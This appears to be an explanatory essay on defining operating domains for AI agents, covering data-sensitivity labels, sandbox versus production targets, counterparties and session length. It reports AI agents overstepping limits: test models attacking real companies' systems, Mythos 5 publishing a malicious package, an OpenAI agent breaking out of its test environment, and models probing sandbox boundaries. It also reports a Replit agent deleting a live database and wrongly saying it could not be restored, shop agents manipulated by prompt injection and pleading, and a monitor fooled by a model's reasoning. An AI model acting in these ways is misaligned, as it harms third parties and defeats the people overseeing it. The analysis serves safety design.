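Changes in the session label are easier to predict than changes in weather, because a harness can often look up a file's label before the agent opens it and calculate exactly what the session label will become. Kravchenko and colleagues show that this calculation is sometimes essential. One of their test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it externally in a single call. The call would pass a check of the session's current label, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. Their system, APPA,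 checks the label that the call would produce, then checks what the tool actually returned.

Recipients' permissions must not change in the same way. Denning observes that if everyone's security class changed with what they accessed, an unclassified user could raise their clearance by opening top secret data. In the payroll run, the session's label may rise, but the accountant's right to read salaries must stay fixed until someone with authority changes it.

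### When everything ends up secret

After an agent reads one payroll record, every later message in the session has the payroll label, including a reply about parking spaces. Researchers call this label creep. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 140 scenarios in which no labelled information had reached the output, and FIDES flagged 94.

FIDES also missed 23 of 40 cases in which information escaped through the agent's decisions instead of its text. For example, an agent that books a meeting with the personnel department only when it finds an underpaid employee reveals that there is one, even if the invitation mentions no salary. Costa and colleagues leave such flows out of their guarantee because preventing them would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret. NeuroTaint, the tracker that *Ghost in the Agent* proposes, flagged only one of the 140 scenarios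 and missed three of the 40 cases. However, it wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in another group, where several sources covered overlapping topics.

Dividing the work among several agents keeps what one agent reads out of another's session. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with over 9,000 abstract tasks and no language model. Using more agents, and giving the sensitive tools to only some of them, reduced the share of tool calls with a high label. Direct links between agents also helped, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Even the ideal layout for each task left some harmless calls with a high label, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to lower labels.

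APPA's harness creates a temporary branch of the session, only when necessary, to read an untrusted document. The branch takes on the document's label and can return only a value from a fixed set, so the original session continues with its old label. Kravchenko and colleagues report task completion of 64.2% to 91% and no successful attack in 1,320 protected episodes. A malicious document can still cause the branch to return the wrong value from the set, such as "approved" instead of "rejected".

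A less cautious approach is to estimate which inputs influenced a tool call and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels this way for an agent based on Qwen3-8B, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests "soft" labels, which would state how much information an output carries about each source. Data sensitivity could then have a numeric limit, much like a rain limit in millimetres, but the measurement would be an estimate of a model's inner workings, and an attacker would have a reason to distort it.

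People can also change a label. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, an email lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action, and the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten separate calls. Prudentia doesn't let users do the same for secrecy, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) relies on trusted code instead of the user. The code releases only narrow values, such as a file path or a time interval, after checking them. For the accounts agent, such code might release an invoice number but not the supplier's explanation of why the bank account has changed.

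Reading can't relax a label, so an operating domain that includes data sensitivity must also state who or what may relax labels, and for which data. Otherwise an agent in regular use will spend much of its time blocked or asking for approval, and its users may start approving requests without reading them.

### The Copilot fault

A label limits an agent only where the software checks it. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised emails marked confidential, even though customers had policies to prevent this. Underhill's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026) reports that Microsoft identified the fault on 21 January and later confirmed it. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes it to a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential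 user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected. However, a sent message may include the earlier emails in its thread. Microsoft has deployed a fix.

Copilot relied on the sensitivity labels that organisations apply to their email, not on FIDES, but the fault would matter just as much to an agent with FIDES. The emails had the right label and the policy covered them, yet Copilot could still reach them through two folders. A tester who tried only messages in the inbox would have found the protection working. Testing this attribute therefore means trying every way the agent can obtain a document, including search results, attachments, caches and saved memory.

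A developer can create a similar gap by leaving out a label. Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework in May. In that release, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public, which Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) lists as a limitation. If someone added an unlabelled payroll search to the accounts agent, the agent could read every salary without changing its session label, and the harness would let it email them to anyone. This default resembles the permissive mode of an ODD statement, which includes whatever the author hasn't mentioned. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would cause more label creep and still leave the salaries public, so a safe default for the payroll search would also have to restrict who can read its results.

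## Target systems: cybersecurity tests that reached the real internet

The damage an agent can do depends heavily on its target system. An unlabelled search tool would do little harm if the payroll folder contained only invented employees. An operating domain can restrict an agent to a sandbox or staging copy rather than live production systems, much as an ODD can restrict a vehicle to a closed site. In 2026, four AI companies learned that agents they believed were in sandboxes had been on the open internet.

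### Four incidents with one test provider

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well it can carry out cyberattacks. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built the exercises that reached the real internet. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew that the connection was open.

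Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. In 141,006 runs it found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, and it reported them on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed. In August, while collecting transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, staff found a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Its assessment, published in September, covers these runs:

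| Model | Why it looked beyond its assigned target | How it described the systems it reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to publish a malicious software package for the fictional company to install | Simulated | The session timed out |
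| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | A replica of the internet, and eventually real | It recognised a real company and stopped attacking |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made its target unreachable | Part of the exercise | It ran out of tokens |

### The evidence in front of the models

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the run's tool results one at a time, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly identified the systems as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and published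 the package to a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed the package before the repository removed it less than an hour later.

The research model investigated more carefully, using roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real. It found genuine security certificates but also replies that seemed too fast, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to be real, compared with 31% in the original run.

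Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. When Anthropic inserted questions into the transcript, the model answered 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When asked who had granted the authorisation, the model always acknowledged that it didn't cover a real company's system.

Anthropic also edited the transcripts and replayed them to see what would have stopped the models. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old barely changed the rate, which was 67%. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

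Mythos 5 also responded poorly to indirect evidence. In replays of one decision point, it wrote that the target might be real about 11% of the time when signs of a real system were weaker and about 88% when they were stronger, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. When told directly that the host was on the public internet, it never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish.

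These replays began partway through a run, with earlier actions already in the transcript, so the percentages are poor estimates of how often a fresh run would go wrong. The comparison between conditions is more reliable. Stating the location or permission explicitly worked much better than leaving clues from which the model could have inferred it.

### What the companies concluded

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, because the models had often described the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said. It now identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to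 complete a narrow task. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise.

The July report had also described it as somewhat encouraging that the research model stopped on its own. But when Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target again had the same name as a real company, and that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google found no damage and did not consider the behaviour misalignment, according to *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026). Stopping counts in Gemini's favour, but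 Anthropic's first verdict was also fairly mild and changed after a closer analysis.

Meta confirmed a similar breach by its Muse Spark model on 5 August. Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites one person familiar with the matter who said the model had also changed the other company's internal systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

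Two incidents involving OpenAI models had different causes. OpenAI acknowledged, in a statement quoted in Willison's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), that one of its models had exploited a real website because of Irregular's misconfiguration. In the earlier breakout, no one had left a connection open, and an OpenAI agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

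### Three domains that nobody compared

In the vehicle standards' terms, Anthropic had designed its tests for a sealed network, but the target domain, Irregular's real environment, included the internet. Comparing the two on paper might have revealed the difference before any model ran. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that some evaluations need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Irregular now plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers.

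The current domain, meaning the conditions at a given moment, also changed during the runs. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30 of 1,881, while Opus 4.7 worked on its proper target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company. According to Irregular, such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, so testers who read only a sample of transcripts would probably have missed them. Testers could have found the fault before the run by trying to open an outside connection from every machine in the exercise, including the target machines, through which the research model got online.

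A check of this kind can go out of date because, as Irregular points out, someone may register a real website under a fictional company's name after the exercise is built. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who objects that Irregular also blames human oversight and the obscurity of the real domain. Repeating the check would directly address only names registered after the exercise was built.

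The fallback failed too, at least for the early version of Opus 4.6. After making its target unreachable, the model tried to end the task with a command, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended. The equivalent for a vehicle would be a car that tries to pull over but can't stop. In a replay, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then ended the task every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

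Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there. Comparing the domains would not have prevented this, because the access was intended. Under the rule on general attributes, an entry that permits "the internet" includes every system connected to it. The entry would also have to name the sites an agent may use and what it may do on them.

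### Sandbox, staging and production as values

The three values differ in what separates the agent from live systems and in how much people can undo afterwards:

| Value | What isolates it | What people can undo | What makes the label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | No network route to outside systems, and no real data | Almost everything, by deleting the sandbox and building another | An open connection |
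| Staging | Its own databases, accounts and credentials (the passwords and keys that give access to other systems) | Changes to the copy, by restoring it | A credential or connection that works on a live system |
| Production | Nothing except the limits on the agent's permissions | Some data, from backups, but not an email that someone has read | Nothing, since this is the least protected value |

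Staging is the easiest to get wrong because a useful rehearsal copy has to resemble the live system. Suppose the accounts office copies its live software to test the invoice agent and replaces the ledger with a test version, but forgets to replace the key for the bank. When the agent processes a practice invoice for £4,200, the joinery firm receives real money. The office can restore the test ledger in minutes, but it has to ask the firm to return the payment.

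This agent is connected to a staging ledger and a production payment system. An operational design domain should therefore state whether each connection is staging or production, instead of giving one value for the whole deployment. A connection should count as production if the agent's actions through it have live effects, whatever the server is called.

Reversibility also depends on how far the effects have spread. The public repository could remove Mythos 5's package, but that did not undo the installations on 15 other organisations' systems. A sandbox makes actions reversible only while their effects stay inside it.

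### The Replit deletion

In a more ordinary failure in July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company whose service builds apps from plain-language requests, deleted a database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. According to The Stack, this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit at the time used the same database for preview, testing and production. The agent had no separate database to experiment on, so the instruction not to make changes was the main protection for the live data.

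The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but a backup existed. Lemkin described the project as a demonstration app, but the deleted data was real and he estimated that he lost about 100 hours of work. An agent's claims about what people can undo are evidently no more reliable than its claims about where it is.

Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the change as a beta release. Replit says each app now has two databases and the agent cannot modify the production one. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users can restore the development database to a saved checkpoint and the production database to an earlier point in time, with seven days of history on the Core plan. Restoring a live database can erase newer data, so a shop that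 goes back to Monday may lose Tuesday's orders.

The separation has one deliberate exception. When a user publishes an app, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted columns and tables, also apply to production. The agent can therefore still cause a loss of live data if the user publishes without noticing a deletion, although testing in development makes the mistake easier to catch.

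In an undated post on Replit's user forum, *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user reports having spent months telling the agent that the databases were separate, yet it kept treating them as one. In an exchange the post quotes, the agent acknowledged that data it had been writing to the development database would not carry over to production. The user lost time, but the block on changing production did not depend on the agent understanding it, so this mistake was much safer than the one Lemkin's agent made.

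Tests from 2026 complicate the case for separation because they suggest that agents may try to get around it. Anthropic gave its models simulated tasks in software engineering, data engineering and DevOps (the work of running software systems) that they could not complete without probing or breaking a sandbox boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted this in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and Claude Opus 5 in 15%. The newer Mythos 5.1 never did. The trend is encouraging, but models may behave differently if they recognize that a task is simulated. A boundary still has to hold when an agent can't complete its task inside it, because the agent then has the most reason to test it.

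### Who should establish the target system

A vehicle can identify a road in several independent ways. It can use the highway authority's signs and maps, and it can also check its position and surroundings. These checks don't guarantee good driving, as Waymo's trouble with roadworks showed, but a map error will often conflict with what the cameras detect.

An agent learns about its target system mostly from its instructions and tool results. Developers deliberately make sandboxes and staging copies look like production, so a realistic appearance is weak evidence that a system is real. Vehicle test tracks may also have imitation streets, but the car's position shows that it is on a track. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when the evidence is unclear, because many of their training environments are simulations.

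The agent is therefore a poor choice for determining which system it is in, but it can still help by respecting a stated limit. Anthropic now advises its test partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the connection is open by mistake, whereas the old wording becomes false and gives the model a reason to explain away what it finds.

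Instructions can become less effective during a run, however. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A harness could repeat the reminder before each consequential action. It could also attach the target system's name to every tool result, but that name would come from the same configuration that was wrong at Irregular.

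Network controls and credentials are better ways to set the boundary because they work regardless of what the agent concludes. Anthropic's guidance is to block every outside connection except the one to the model and to verify this before every evaluation. Credentials can separate resources that network controls can't, such as two databases on one server. Both can fail, as OpenAI's breakout showed, so someone also needs to watch the run.

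Monitoring should not rely on the agent's own account of which environment it is in. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed.

For the accounts agent, the entry might read "staging only: test ledger, test bank account, internal mail". The network and credentials would enforce this limit, and the harness would confirm before each session that the live bank rejects the agent's key. Until that check succeeds, it is safest to assume the agent is in production. The harness would also need to repeat the check during long sessions, because an administrator can change a network rule or a key at any time, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between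 10 and 34 hours.

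## Counterparties: agents that buy, sell and negotiate

An agent that uses only the systems its developers intended can still lose money to the people and agents it deals with there. A supplier may press the accounts agent for early payment, or a customer may talk a shop's agent into a discount, without breaking into any system. An operating domain therefore also needs an entry for counterparties. Researchers have studied counterparties in simulated markets, in an office shop and in settings where several people's agents share one resource.

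### A market with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Microsoft, simulates a market in which language models represent both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 invented customers can buy from 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory, messages some of the restaurants' agents and receives proposals listing items and prices. It accepts a proposal by sending a payment. At the start, it doesn't know the restaurants' prices, and their agents don't know the customer's budget.

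Each purchase has a score:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value is twice the average price of the items. If the flautas cost $11 on average, a suitable meal is worth $22, so a customer who pays $10 for one gains $12. A customer who requires live music and pays $8 at a restaurant without it loses $8. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases.

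When the market gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. When the agents had to write their own search queries, the leading models still did better than a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. Lengthening the list of search results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

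The agents were also hasty, choosing the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did so in some conditions. Taking the first offer does no harm if the offers are equal, but an agent that pays before a second one arrives can't know whether they are. In such a market, a restaurant gains more by answering quickly than by improving its food or lowering its prices. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this haste also contributes to the trouble with long lists, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer early.

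In another test, some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. They invented a Michelin listing, claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants or inserted instructions to the customer's agent. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. The inserted instructions often redirected every payment by GPT-4o and two small open models, and false claims about awards and popularity also influenced the small models.

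Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant to lies but among the quickest to accept a first offer. Developers would have to test separately for being fooled by lies and for accepting offers too quickly. They could deal with quick acceptance outside the model, for example by having the harness hold back payment until three offers have arrived or an hour has passed. Neither side in the market learned from earlier deals, but real customers do, as Anthropic found when it let Claude run a shop.

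### The office shop and its customers

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. The agent chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. Anthropic employees immediately tried to make it misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but it often gave in to ordinary pleading. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and a free tungsten cube, and it priced other metal cubes below cost. One employee questioned why it offered a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

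The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) ran its agent on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and Anthropic instructed it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, and discounts fell by about 80%. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Anthropic considers the checking procedures much more useful than the chief executive, which ran on the same model as the first agent and shared many of its weaknesses.

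The fall in discounts is an uncertain measure of the agent's progress, because part of it may reflect a change in the customers. Anthropic says its employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts and had moved on to other tricks. One claimed that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for the chief executive. The agent accepted this without evidence and ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had been elected to run the business. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop, and they found new ways to get things for free.

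By June 2026 Andon Labs had agents running a shop and a café. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick another of its agents, Vendo, which was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff. The number of requests caused more trouble than the deception. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the conference. This was a single demonstration, but it suggests that limiting how many parties an agent serves at once may be as useful as limiting which parties it serves.

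### Haggling between unequal agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, who could not intervene once bargaining began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. They haggled over prices, with one seller's agent asking $75 for an old folding bike and settling for $65. The software picked agents at random to act next, so replying quickly gave them no advantage, unlike in the simulated restaurant market.

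Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. On average, people with Opus completed about two more deals, and the same item sold for $3.64 more when Opus represented the seller, in a market where the median price was $12. Haiku sold a folding bike for $38, less than Opus got for it from the same buyer. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

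The people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 means fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. The ability of the other side's agent is thus an operating condition that affects the result but is hard for either the agent or its user to observe. The participants were colleagues who each got $100 from Anthropic, so the gap in results appeared without anyone trying to cheat.

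### Whose instructions count

Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training Claude to be helpful, which led it to deal with customers as a friend would. The developer of a bargaining agent has to separate the people the agent works for from those it only talks to. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules for this.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) calls the parties whose instructions carry weight "principals": Anthropic, operators (the companies that build products on Claude) and users. Everything else is a non-principal, including the other side's agent in a negotiation, documents, search results and tool results. Claude should treat instructions from these sources as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note them and decide what to do based on what its principals want. In a negotiation, it should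 be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests, and it may be suspicious of an agent that turns out to be adversarial.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) reaches a similar result by ranking instructions. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, the developer, the user and default guidelines. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. The clerk could therefore tell the accounts agent to follow the delivery instructions in the joinery firm's email without authorising a request in the same email to change the bank account. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still placed this ranking at the core of the rules. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match it.

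A shop's customer is hard to place in either scheme. Someone who types a request to the agent is normally a user, entitled to give it instructions, but the same person is on the opposite side of the bargain when they discuss price. The operator can resolve this only by specifying what the customer may decide, for example which snack to buy but not what it costs. The word "counterparty" in an operating domain should therefore refer to a party's role in a particular matter.

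### Four properties of a counterparty

The experiments suggest describing each type of counterparty by four properties, which differ in how easily anyone can check them:

| Property | Values | What the harness can check | How the entry can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Known or unknown | A login, or an address already on file | Someone has taken over the account |
| Kind | Human or agent | Little, unless the party declares it | An agent presents itself as a person |
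| Interests | Aligned or opposed | Nothing directly, so the developer must decide for each subject | A partner on delivery dates is an opponent on price |
| Access to the context | Able or unable to place text there | Which messages and fields reach the model | A form has a comments box that nobody considered |

What a party says is poor evidence of whether it is human. In the first phase of Project Vend, the agent promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a dog apologised for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving house. Agents can publish descriptions of themselves, but a deceptive agent can publish a false one. Whether a party is human still matters because an agent can answer at once and repeat an approach thousands of times, which is an advantage against buyers that take the first offer.

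Interests are the least objective of the four. The joinery firm and its customer both want the invoice paid correctly, but they may disagree about the amount and the due date. The safest default is to record interests as opposed on any subject where one side's gain is the other's loss, however friendly the other side seems.

Access to the context is the easiest property to establish, because a developer can trace every field that reaches the model. A supplier that sends an email can include instructions in it, which it couldn't do by picking a delivery date from a fixed list. This property also determines whether a deliberate attacker can reach the model. For the accounts agent, the entry might read "suppliers on file, human or agent, able to send text, opposed on price and payment terms; no change to amount, due date or bank account at a supplier's request". Code could enforce the restriction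 on changes. Because the developers can't specify in the entry how capable the supplier's agent is, they would do best to test the accounts agent against the strongest models they can obtain.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

The four properties describe a single counterparty, but some failures appear only in groups. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the others, agents competed to get software changes merged before a deadline, found urgent appointments in a fully booked clinic, or arranged a group's food order or trip. In the teams, no agent took orders from another agent's user, so the agents were counterparties with partly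 opposed interests.

The table gives group results for two Claude models, with the separate agents able to message one another:

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software changes: share of best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
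| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, one member of the group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. The request had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but it entered that agent's context before payment in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paying this early resembles the first-offer problem in the restaurant market.

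The size of the group seems to affect how agents behave. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, though some of that drop may have other causes because Paliskara and colleagues used different scenarios for each team size. Behaviour also depends on which models are in the group. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Developers who had tested their agent only alongside copies of Opus 5 would not have seen this happen.

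One agent often can't serve everyone, because people who share a clinic or a budget may use different companies' agents and may not want to pool their information. Separate agents can also do better than the comparison suggests. With stricter booking instructions, the Opus 5 clinic team reached 95.3%, well above the single agent, which did not have those instructions. In the group orders, 73.1% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when payment was blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 45.5% when the researchers simply reran them. But the block has to be built into the shared ordering system, which the developer of one user's agent usually doesn't control.

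The harness in the group orders also delivered messages from other users' agents as user messages. Under OpenAI's ranking, plain text in a user message has a user's authority. A product built this way could let a counterparty give the agent instructions simply because its messages are delivered as user messages.

Similarity between agents can cause problems even when each agent behaves sensibly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services and left some capacity unused.

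The prompts in that experiment could include a number, either the same one for all nine agents in a group or a different one for each. Both arrangements used the same overall set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped. For two models, the collective results still differed markedly, and groups with varied numbers wasted less capacity. Testing one agent at a time would have missed the problem, because individual agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both arrangements. An operating domain for a shared resource should therefore limit the number of other agents and state whether they are likely to be copies of the same model with the same input.

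### Traffic that bargains

The British vehicle taxonomy describes other road users by type and density, and both apply to software agents to some extent. "Suppliers on file" is a type of counterparty. As for density, a harness can count the agents using a budget more easily than a car can measure traffic. Unlike most pedestrians, though, an agent's counterparties may bargain with it, and some may spend months looking for its weaknesses, as Anthropic's employees did with the shop.

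One reply is that people on the road can exploit caution too. If they know that a driverless car will always brake, pedestrians can step off the kerb without waiting and drivers can cut in. If enough people learn this, the car will meet behaviour that differs from what its engineers tested, even though the types and density of road users stay the same. The difference between road users and counterparties is therefore partly one of degree.

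The two cases differ more in what the other party can gain. The pedestrian can make the car stop or wait, which delays the passenger. A customer who finds the right argument can obtain goods, refunds or a signed contract, and can post the wording online for others to use against every shop that runs the same agent. The shop's owner would be more likely to notice others using it from the record of refunds and discounts than from a count of counterparties. The owner could set a rule that a sudden rise in either refunds or discounts suspends the agent's authority over prices until someone has tested the agent again.

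## Session length and memory: agents that run for days

A shop's agent that can resist its customers still has to keep track of stock, orders and cash for as long as it runs, which may be days. A session-length limit seems like one of the easier entries to write in an operating domain, because a harness can count hours or steps without interpreting text. It is harder to decide whether to count hours or steps, and what to do with the count when the agent starts afresh.

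### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, tested whether agents could run a simulated vending machine over a long period. They founded Andon Labs, which also worked on Anthropic's office shop. The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day for the location. It had to find wholesalers, order by email, set prices and get the machine restocked. Each job was simple, but a run could last 2,000 messages and typically consumed about 25 million tokens. The model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, although it could save notes and look them up later. Each model had five runs:

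| Model | Average final net worth | Worst run | Sales stopped (average) | History reached 30,000 tokens (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | Day 102 | Day 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | Day 86 | Day 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | Day 35 | Day 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | Day 71 | Day 57 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | Day 8 | Day 32 |

One person who tried the same task for five hours finished with $844. Sonnet did much better on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing.

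Many of the breakdowns began when an agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived, when they might come later in the day. Restocking then failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents usually got sidetracked. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, treated a continuing $2 fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Haiku gave a supplier one second to refund goods that had in fact been delivered. For about 1,300 messages, o3-mini described its tool calls in words instead of making them. A few runs recovered, including one in which Gemini 2.0 Flash sat idle for hundreds of messages before noticing the date on an old email.

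These results are from early 2025, and newer models hold up much better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and adds suppliers who overcharge or go out of business and customers who demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) reports average final balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 and $10,537 for Grok 4.7. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of decline.

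Agents could still trade much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. An agent can also score poorly without losing track of its task. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised the test, remembered details from the original paper and suspected that its suppliers were fake. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and haggled weakly. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test with several vending sites, points out that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

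### Time, text and saved notes

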